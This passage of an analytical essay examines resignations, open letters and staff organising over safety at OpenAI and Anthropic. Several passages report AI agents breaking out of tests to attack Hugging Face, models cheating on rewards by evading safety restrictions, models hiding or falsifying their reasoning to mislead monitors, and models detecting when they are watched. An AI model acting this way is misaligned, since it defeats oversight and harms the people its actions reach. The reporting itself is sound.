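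All six spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares, and former members of a disappointed team may well share a grievance. Five said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired Altman and then had to take him back after a staff revolt. If so, office politics may explain the shortage just as well as a change in how highly the leaders ranked safety. The sixth said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning, which would suggest that OpenAI recruited people with a promise it made little effort to keep.

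### Leike resigns and OpenAI replies

Sutskever announced in May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. He had not returned to work since Altman's reinstatement, and Kahn's sources said he no longer helped run Superalignment. He was polite about the company, writing that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". Outsiders cannot tell from that statement what he thought of the company's priorities.

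Leike left a couple of days later and was much more direct in his posts on X, which Goldman and Kahn (2024) quoted in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about OpenAI's "core priorities" for some time, until they "reached a breaking point", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. He finished by telling the remaining employees, "I am counting on you," and asking them to change the culture.

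Leike clearly blamed the leaders' priorities. His claim about the culture is hard for an outsider to check, but five of Kahn's sources supported his claim that his team had struggled to get computing power.

OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. The company said it was spreading the team's work across its other groups.

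Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied on X the day after Leike's posts. They thanked him and agreed that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Axios reported that they also said that if a model took longer to reach OpenAI's safety bar, it was "ok if that pushes out release timelines". OpenAI had launched GPT-4o days earlier, reportedly after hurried safety tests.

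They also described a different approach to research, which Kahn understood as putting much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was currently developing than on theoretical ways to make later, more powerful models safe. This is a respectable position, and someone who holds it might cut Superalignment's budget without caring any less about safety. But if OpenAI's leaders had come to doubt the value of the team's research, they could have withdrawn the pledge and said why. The people who had joined because of the pledge would then have known that it no longer held.

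Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, went to Anthropic, while Sutskever started his own company. Meyer (2024) wrote in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Sutskever and Schulman had left to concentrate more on safe AI. Leike's move to a competitor is a reason to treat his general criticism with some caution, but it does not explain why so many other people gave the same account of the computing power.

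### Kokotajlo counts the departures

Axios wrote that the May resignations were at least as likely to be the "last gasp of dissent" against OpenAI's strategy of speed as a sign of a larger split. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term safety had left in 2024. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and resigned in April 2024. He said he had "gradually lost trust" in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly.

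He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained, which means about 14, or about 47 per cent, had left. He counted people who tried to make sure that future systems at least as capable as humans would not cause a catastrophe, but not those who worked only on the safety of OpenAI's current products. Goldman named ten of those who had left, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman.

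Both numbers were Kokotajlo's approximations, given about four months after he left the company, although he still had friends there. Deciding who belongs in such a group also takes some judgement. With only 30 people in total, moving two between those who left and those who stayed would change the result to 40 or 53 per cent. "Nearly half" is therefore a reasonable description, but the figure is less reliable than one from personnel records.

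Kokotajlo said the departures had not been coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". He couldn't speak for all of them, but he suspected that most agreed with him that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also acknowledged that some former members of Superalignment were doing similar research on other teams, so the work continued even though OpenAI had lost many of its safety researchers.

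An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The spokesperson did not answer Kokotajlo's claim, either by giving OpenAI's own count or by showing how many of its other researchers had left in the same months. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of the loss was unusual, but half a specialist group in eight months is a lot even in an industry with high turnover.

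Some prominent researchers would not have regarded the loss as serious. Goldman mentioned Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who think AGI is decades away and fears of it are overhyped. But she pointed out that research on AGI safety had produced some of the best methods for controlling existing models, for example to stop them from writing malware. The departures might therefore hurt OpenAI even if the sceptics are right about AGI.

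### Resignations that blamed the company

Like Leike, Zoë Hitzig and David Robinson attributed their departures mainly to how OpenAI was run.

Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in the New York Times in February 2026, after two years as a researcher there. She had "deep reservations" about the company's plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that users had told the chatbot about their illnesses, their relationships and their belief in God because they thought they were talking to a program with no ulterior motive, and that advertising based on this material could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knew how to understand or prevent. OpenAI promised to label the adverts and to keep them from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Hitzig expected the company to stop keeping these promises because of the economic incentives it was creating, and that she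 compared its direction with Facebook's.

Her complaint was about a business decision rather than human extinction, which shows how much "safety" can cover. The leaders who made that decision are therefore responsible for it. Her main worry was a prediction that outsiders can check over the next few years by watching what OpenAI does with its adverts.

Robinson published his reasons for resigning in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, in the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He was well placed to know how OpenAI checked models before release. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express.

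Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", releasing a system and improving its safeguards as problems emerge. CursDeGuvernare's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează* summarised his argument that this method is bound to fail occasionally, and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, which have several layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot lead to a disaster. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had not met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft safe or running a reactor. He also wrote that staff were in too much of a rush to consider major changes very often, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*.

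Robinson thought OpenAI shared its culture with the rest of Silicon Valley, where companies have done very well through trial and error, and he did not portray Altman as a villain. But OpenAI's leaders decide how often it launches models and whom it hires, so Robinson was still criticizing their priorities, though less personally than Leike did.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company made sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it would "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI had paused some training that summer, but it did so after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Robinson's point was that a company handling such systems should not wait for an accident to learn what it needs to fix. The spokesperson also listed changes that come closer to answering him, including tighter security where OpenAI trains and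 tests its models, better real-time monitoring and more work with outside evaluators.

Robinson seems to have been a reluctant critic. 华尔街见闻 noted that on 10 September he was still advertising for someone to edit safety documents at OpenAI. Matias (2026), who knows him, called him principled and pragmatic, and argued that people should take notice when someone like that decides he cannot solve a problem from the inside. This is a friend's opinion, but the reasoning is sound, because a resignation is better evidence when it comes from someone slow to complain than from a longtime critic.

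### Resignations that blamed the race

Steven Adler left OpenAI at the end of 2024 after four years and announced his departure in January 2025. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quoted him calling the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He wrote that no lab had solved alignment, and that the faster they raced, the less likely anyone was to solve it in time. He called the situation a "really bad equilibrium" because even if one lab truly wanted to be responsible, others could cut corners to catch up, which forced everyone to go faster.

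On this account, leaders' good intentions make little difference, because careful and careless leaders face the same pressure. Altman responded to such pressure on the day of Adler's announcement, when he said he would bring forward some of OpenAI's releases because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had apparently matched the leading American models at a fraction of the cost.

Nine months after his post, Adler publicly challenged Altman's claim to have dealt with the mental health problems linked to ChatGPT, a much more specific criticism of OpenAI than the post had made. When people announce a resignation, they may share only the part of their opinion that they are ready to publish that week.

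Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and had never worked in safety. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere but had come to think that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than humans unless governments intervened or the whole industry agreed to slow down.

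Coxon's posts on X were harsher. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduced most of the thread. He called it a "hubristic gamble" to accept the race and try to solve alignment at top speed. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement on pacing between American labs more likely, but preventing a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

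Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Neither company had an immediate comment for her, but some of Coxon's former colleagues commented publicly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. But he also wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" and that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about what might happen later if AI systems began to improve themselves. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, posting in a personal capacity,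 added that more senior employees were more concerned and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at Anthropic think the technology could be catastrophic and that nobody has a reliable way to control it. Hubinger did not confirm Coxon's main accusation, that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. He and Coxon seem to agree about the facts but disagree about what a responsible company should do. Hubinger presumably thinks that trying one's best at the frontier is better than leaving it to others, while Coxon thinks nobody should be trying this under such conditions.

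Even so, this is some of the best evidence to come out of any of the resignations. Hubinger still worked for the company he was describing, which was preparing to sell its shares to the public. Coxon denied that the talk of extinction was a marketing stunt. Cynics often suspect AI companies of using such talk to make their products sound powerful, but telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future products would be a poor way to advertise them.

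### Resignations that blamed neither

Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI, left the company in October 2024. He concluded that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, and neither was the rest of the world. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this, and that being on track to be ready in time was a different question. Without that context, newspapers could easily turn his conclusion into an accusation.

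Brundage said he was leaving because he wanted to publish on more subjects than OpenAI would allow, wanted to be less biased and to look less biased, and had already told the executives and the board most of what he thought they should do. Meyer reported that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what Brundage could say in his research. Brundage put it more mildly, saying that some limits were reasonable for a company in OpenAI's position and that he had helped to write them, but "for me the constraints have become too much".

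Meyer suggested another motive that Brundage did not mention. OpenAI had given parts of his job to newly hired senior people over the years, and his economics researchers were about to move to its new chief economist. This is speculation, but it would be an ordinary reason to leave. Brundage had also shown a draft of his post to several people, including Altman, so he may have softened it. He wrote at length that companies cut corners on safety because they assume their competitors will and have no way to check. That is close to Adler's argument, but Brundage said he was not talking about OpenAI in particular.

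OpenAI wished him well and offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence. OpenAI also split up his AGI Readiness team and moved some of its projects to the Mission Alignment team that Joshua Achiam was building. It broke up that team too, sixteen months later.

Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 is much harder to interpret. He had led its Safeguards Research team and planned to study poetry next. His resignation letter warned that "the world is in peril". CNN reported that he wrote of dangers beyond AI, referred to the company only vaguely and gave no clear reason for leaving, though some readers took the warning as a verdict on Anthropic. He did say he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that he had constantly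 felt pressure to set aside what mattered most.

Anthropic thanked Sharma and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its safeguards more broadly. Two weeks later it dropped its pledge to pause. Sharma may have resigned because he knew this was coming and disliked it, or he may have just wanted to write poetry. His letter is good evidence that a senior safety researcher was unhappy, but weak evidence about anything Anthropic had done.

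### Whether to leave or to stay

People worried about a lab's direction disagree about whether resigning helps. Coxon urged other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions, rather than put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". When he left OpenAI, Brundage still advised most people to take a job there if they could get one. He argued that regulation settles few of the important decisions at a frontier lab, so much depends on who works there and how careful they are.

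One reason to leave is that it can inform outsiders. The public would know much less about Superalignment's computing power if Leike had stayed and kept quiet. Leaving may also help the person think with less bias. Kokotajlo thought that which opinions seem reasonable to employees depends on what most of their colleagues think and on what they are paid to believe, so "it's not surprising" that each company concludes that humanity will be better off if that company wins the race. Brundage admitted that working at OpenAI had probably biased him, however hard he tried to be impartial.

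A person who leaves also withholds their labour, but the effect depends on the job. When a pretraining researcher such as Coxon leaves, the lab may build its next model slightly more slowly. When a safety researcher leaves, the lab probably builds the model just as fast but knows less about how it will behave. The lab can replace either in time, perhaps with someone who worries less. Those who move to another frontier lab, as Leike did, still work for the industry, though they may do more good with a better budget.

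The strongest reason to stay, as Hirschman's work suggests, is that resignations leave a company with fewer internal critics. Superalignment suffered from this before anyone on the team had formally resigned. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power, and after November 2023 he wasn't there to make them. Former employees also can no longer see what is happening inside the company. Brundage expected this and thought there was enough public information to make up for it. Public information may be enough for research on government policy, but it is much less useful to someone whose job was to read test results before a launch.

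Hubinger and Marks stayed in their jobs, kept their access to the models and told the public roughly what Coxon had said about the danger. This would be hard at a company that punished employees for speaking out, and a lab may tolerate such warnings only as long as the employee also says something kind about the lab. But safety researchers who want to warn the public do not always have to resign first.

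Nobody has shown whether staying or resigning works better overall. Much seems to depend on whether the person can still change anything. Someone who can delay a release should probably be slow to give up that power, while someone whose managers have ignored their warnings for a year loses little by leaving. Kokotajlo was glad he had joined OpenAI and felt he had probably made a positive difference there, but he wished he had left sooner.

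Robinson was already working at OpenAI in May 2024, when Leike asked its employees to change the culture, and he stayed for more than two years afterward. He had more influence than most employees, since he helped write the company's main safety policy and oversaw its reports on successive models. By the end he had concluded that the pressure for safety would have to come from outside.

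## Warnings, open letters and organising by staff

Far more employees complain about safety than resign over it. Hirschman called such complaints "voice", and at a frontier lab they range from a quiet conversation with a manager to a campaign run by employees of several companies. People usually begin in private, where they risk less and a manager can still fix the problem without embarrassment.

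### From a private word to a public campaign

An employee risks very little by telling a manager about a safety problem, except perhaps a reputation for slowing things down. It often works, because many safety problems are mistakes that nobody wants to defend. Outsiders rarely hear about these conversations, but the employee can learn a lot about the company's real priorities from the manager's answer.

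If that fails, the employee can use a formal channel, such as a reporting line, a safety committee or the board. This leaves a dated record, so executives can't easily claim later that nobody told them. Unless the channel is anonymous, the record also shows who complained, and the manager who made the original decision may take the complaint as an accusation. The company still decides how to respond and whether anyone else finds out. In a 2024 open letter, 13 current and former lab employees objected that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", The Hill reported.

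A joint letter to management is safer for each person who signs it, since a company can dismiss one researcher more easily than forty. It also shows that the signatories share the concern. But they have to agree on the wording, which tends to make the letter milder.

Speaking in public is riskier, because the employee may break a confidentiality agreement, annoy colleagues and lower the value of everyone's shares, including their own. In a post that Mowshowitz quoted, Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he could say so. OpenAI dismissed him in October 2026 but denies that this was because he had spoken out. Outsiders usually hear only an employee's conclusion, because the employee can't publish the test results behind it.

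One objection to a lab slowing down is that its rivals will carry on. Employees of one lab can't answer this alone, but by organising across companies they can at least find out whether their counterparts want the same thing. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees used this reasoning in an open letter about military AI. They accused government officials of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. However, employees who talk to a competitor's staff about work can easily be suspected of leaking secrets.

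### OpenAI's executives and the warning about monitoring

Two OpenAI employees complained in private months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story from September, describes their emails telling top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

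DT Next, which carried the full story, adds that staff had spent months raising concerns about testing. They had also asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. Two employees said managers brushed these questions aside or acted on them too slowly. Employees also said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved.

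Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company was committed to safety and took any concern seriously. He said OpenAI had internal channels for reporting safety issues and had acted immediately on flaws found by outside researchers. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said the company had slowed some of its AI development. In the remarks the newspaper printed, he did not dispute the emails or explain the executives' answer to them.

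The reporters had seen the emails, so the warning is much better documented than most anonymous complaints, but the claim that OpenAI did nothing afterwards depends on the employees' word. The New York Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the story disclosed. Hindsight is a more general problem, because a company with thousands of employees must receive many warnings, and after an accident reporters look for the ones that came true. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar emails its executives ignored without harm, or how many they acted on.

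Even so, the attack suggests that these two employees had found a real weakness. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. Closer monitoring might not have stopped the agents from getting out, but OpenAI should have learned sooner what they were doing if it had monitored them more closely.

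Outsiders who reported security flaws to OpenAI described similar treatment. In July researchers at Hacktron, a security company, showed that they could break into OpenAI's systems, and Stuckey wrote to them that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security research non-profit, said that his team's report of a serious bug had languished in OpenAI's official reporting programme until he contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company, who all responded well. The official programme ought to work just as well for people who don't have friends at OpenAI.

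Some staff at OpenAI felt able to raise concerns. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed together, wrote to the company's safety committees in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that, until then, staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". This is compatible with the emails, since a company can let people speak freely and still ignore what they say. OpenAI's managers do sometimes listen. The day before the New York Times published its story, the company said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. By then, however, OpenAI's systems had hacked or tried to breach several organisations.

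### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They worried that if AI systems take over AI research and design their own successors, each generation might build the next faster than people can understand or control it. The employees wrote that society might need to "buy time" to deal with the dangers, but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

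They therefore asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The tools would presumably include ways to check that a rival lab or country had slowed down. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one, with support from a third party when the time comes.

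On launch day, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub copied the list of signatories. The copy, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The full list includes 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta, with others from smaller labs such as Thinking Machines. The total had passed 1,200 by the following day, according to Nolan. Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, eventually put it at 1,386 including herself, and Korbak and colleagues gave the final number from OpenAI as 394. About four-fifths of the eventual signatories were on the list by the end of the first day, so the organisers must have done most of their recruiting privately.

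The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter. Some of the people who decide how fast the labs develop AI signed it, including Dario Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen. Both companies then officially endorsed it. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its own research had shown the need for such tools a month earlier.

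At these two companies, the letter was not a revolt against management, and Anthropic employees who signed it were agreeing with their chief executive. Meta employees who signed were publicly disagreeing with their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, but on the same day Zuckerberg complained that the rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* called this a fault line inside the industry's biggest names.

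One critic of the letter, the economist Christian Catalini, asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. That is a serious problem for any slowdown, but the signatories asked for an international effort partly because they had no answer to it. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." This is unfair to most of the signatories, since an ordinary engineer can't stop Anthropic, but it is reasonable to say to Amodei, who could at least slow his own company. Others suspected the big labs of wanting rules that would keep smaller competitors out, and the letter is too vague to show whether they were right.

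### What the number of signatories can show

In a post that Mowshowitz quoted, Wang wrote that she was "guesstimating" that the signatories made up about 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab employees. She did not say how she worked this out. Her figures imply a total workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000.

The estimate looks plausible for the two companies with the most signatories. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by the autumn, so the 533 who had signed by launch day would be a tenth of them. OpenAI had roughly 4,000 in 2025, so its 394 signatories would be just under a tenth, though the company has probably grown since. At Google and Meta the share depends on which employees count as frontier lab staff, because both have huge businesses that do not train frontier models. Some signatories worked in those businesses, including one in Google's cloud division and one in the Meta division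 that makes headsets. Counting their signatures but leaving those businesses' staff out of the headcount would overstate the share.

The nine-tenths of staff who did not sign did not necessarily disagree. Some may never have seen the letter, or may sign nothing on principle. Some may have thought it too weak, or not trusted the Trump administration with the job. Others presumably thought the fears were exaggerated. To find out how many belonged to each group, someone would have to survey a random sample of lab employees and convince them that their managers would never see the answers.

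Nearly a quarter of the people on the launch-day list hid their names. Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly agreed with the letter, so fear of their employer is a less obvious explanation than it would be for most letters. The anonymous signers may have doubted that their managers' tolerance would last, or they may have wanted to avoid journalists and abuse on social media.

The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the signatories also disagreed with one another. Many added comments in a personal capacity. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". But Jeremy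 Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think AI was yet developing dangerously fast, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly planned attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. Joshua Achiam, by then OpenAI's chief futurist, did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive".

The letter is good evidence that well over a thousand people, some of them very senior, want the option of a slowdown. It provides little evidence of how many want one now, and it does not measure how many think their own company is careless. Coxon signed it in July and resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, but hundreds of colleagues who also signed presumably had no intention of leaving.

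John Schulman, who had left Anthropic for Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helped to establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. He probably meant the term in its technical sense, in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Many researchers may have worried privately for years while assuming that colleagues at other labs did not. Once they can all see who signed, each can speak up with less fear of being the only one. This may have been the letter's most useful effect, and it did not depend on the US government acting.

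### Staff organise after Coxon's resignation

After Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, a former colleague wrote of his argument in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public" and that this was a good thing. The Irish Times, reprinting a New York Times story based on interviews with a dozen employees of several companies, reported similar conversations at OpenAI, Meta and Google. Staff discussed how to raise awareness of the risks in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners.

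Some of these discussions had begun in July. Nine of the people interviewed said employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met after the Hugging Face attack to talk about what to do, and that many agreed the industry was building AI too quickly. After Coxon's posts, some employees went further than the July letter. Six people said employees were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards.

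Other employees spoke publicly. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to "slow down", and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all". Both had already signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but they were now saying something stronger under their own names. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for regulation, said that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist, and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". He has campaigned for this, so he had reason to welcome it.

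Altman told an employee meeting that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people who attended. Amodei published his essay calling for slower development the same weekend. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and they feared that an agreement among themselves to slow down might break antitrust law, which forbids many kinds of cooperation between competitors. Employees could convince executives of the danger and still be told that nothing could happen until rivals or the government agreed.

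Some employees had evidently begun to doubt that more letters would help. Two interviewees said colleagues joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed and the safety chats they belonged to. Staff who sign a petition tell executives what they want, but not what they will do if they don't get it.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff began as an informal side project. It wants stronger safeguards, and a way for employees to act together when a company goes back on its safety promises. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon resigned. She wrote that people at AI companies might be asking whether they should leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". In Hirschman's terms, she wanted them to use the threat of exit to strengthen their voice.

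OpenAI's staff showed their leverage in November 2023, when their revolt helped to bring Altman back. But their goal then was clear to nearly all of them, and it did not threaten the value of their shares. A demand to pause training would divide the staff and might cost them a great deal of money. It would also be hard to enforce unless the people who train the models joined in.

It is unclear how many members the coalition has or what it has done since its launch. Mishkin kept up the campaign. After OpenAI dismissed the three researchers in October, she urged lab employees to think carefully about what they worked on, because a company could go back on its commitments about how it would use their research. According to Mowshowitz, she added, "Now is a great time to pace," and suggested that they take a long lunch and call their mothers. She was partly joking, but employees could slow their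 work without permission from the US or Chinese government.

### Researchers and executives in November 2026

By November, some employees had gone from requesting the option of a slowdown to asking whether their companies should train new models at all. In the Axios story *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between the power of AI and human control was widening dangerously fast. They described unreleased models that were far more capable than any available to the public and harder to control in tests.

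The sources worried about how the labs train these models as well as how they check them. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for completing tasks, and a more capable model gets better at earning them by cheating, for example by evading a safety restriction. Researchers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But according to the summary of the story in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some internal models had concealed their reasoning or written misleading versions to satisfy the people checking it. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

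Some insiders thought researchers could still solve these problems, while others wanted training to stop. Several employees also said that executives understood the scale of the risk less and less, according to Головне в Україні's *В OpenAI та Anthropic побоюються*, a Ukrainian summary. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) described a split between rank-and-file researchers and executives over how fast to go and whether people could stay in control. Employees feared executives would put profit first.

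OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold a model back "even when it costs us". It had already delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*. After Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei said that rapid development and safety did not necessarily conflict, and promised not to yield to commercial or political pressure. Executives at both companies also argue that advanced AI could bring medical breakthroughs, and that China could overtake the United States if American companies refused to build it.

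Anthropic was right that a model can do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face attack had shown. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI had made a related point in his comment on the July letter, warning that rules for public models alone could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems beyond independent scrutiny. But this reply does not help a company that wants to keep training, because if a model is dangerous even before release, the company has a reason to listen to the employees who would rather not build it yet.

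The anonymous interviews show that a serious dispute exists, but not how large it is. Two dozen people are a tiny part of two companies with more than 9,000 employees combined, and alarmed people are more likely to talk to a reporter than content ones. The "sources" familiar with the debate may not all be employees. Readers can't tell how many interviewees wanted training to stop, how many blamed executives, or whether most came from one company. IBTimes UK noted that the story included no response from executives to the specific charge that they might put profit before safety.

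The technical complaints are easier to believe than the complaints about motives, because named people had already made some of them. Pachocki had said publicly that researchers' ability to monitor a model's reasoning was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", as Korbak and colleagues quoted him. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, had warned in September that models were getting better at recognising when people were watching them, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

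Pachocki's position also makes it hard to divide researchers neatly from executives. Two days before the Axios story, he published an essay calling for industry-wide limits that would let labs go further only if they understood how their models behaved. Altman called it "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) reproduced Altman's post and dismissed the employees' warnings as scaremongering. Some readers evidently trusted neither side.

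Executives and worried researchers seem to agree that the models are becoming harder to control and that somebody should limit them, but they disagree about whether a company should stop training before its rivals do. Altman and Pachocki want limits that apply to everyone, which would let OpenAI continue until the others agree. The employees who want training to stop think that is too long to wait.

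## Why staff stay silent: contracts, dismissals and legal protection

Most frontier lab employees never comment publicly on how their lab handles safety. Many are probably content, but their silence is weak evidence that they agree with their leaders. A worried employee may keep quiet because of a contract, money, fear of dismissal, or a legitimate need for secrecy. A company that removes one of these reasons may leave the others in place.

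Some contracts include a non-disparagement clause, which forbids a person to criticise a present or former employer, usually even if the criticism is true. Some also forbid people to mention the clause, so outsiders don't know about it and may read too much into a former employee's silence.

A financial stake in the company can also keep staff silent, even without a contract clause. In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked a court to consider their arguments in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that "a large fraction of my life's savings are in OpenAI equity" and that he could lose a lot if Musk won. He took part anyway, but others with so much of their savings in one company would presumably have stayed out.

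Employees' fear of dismissal depends on what they think happened to the last person who complained. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower laws, argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that other employees notice this.

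Some silence is legitimate. A lab has good reasons to protect its model designs, its customers' data and the details of any security weakness, and a researcher who published a model's instructions for making a pathogen would do harm. Labs also have reason to worry about spying. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* notes that a few weeks before the company's best-known dismissals, authorities had arrested someone accused of bugging sensitive meetings there. A conscientious employee may be very worried and still complain only inside the company. But the same confidentiality rules can also hide a failed safety test.

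### OpenAI's exit agreements

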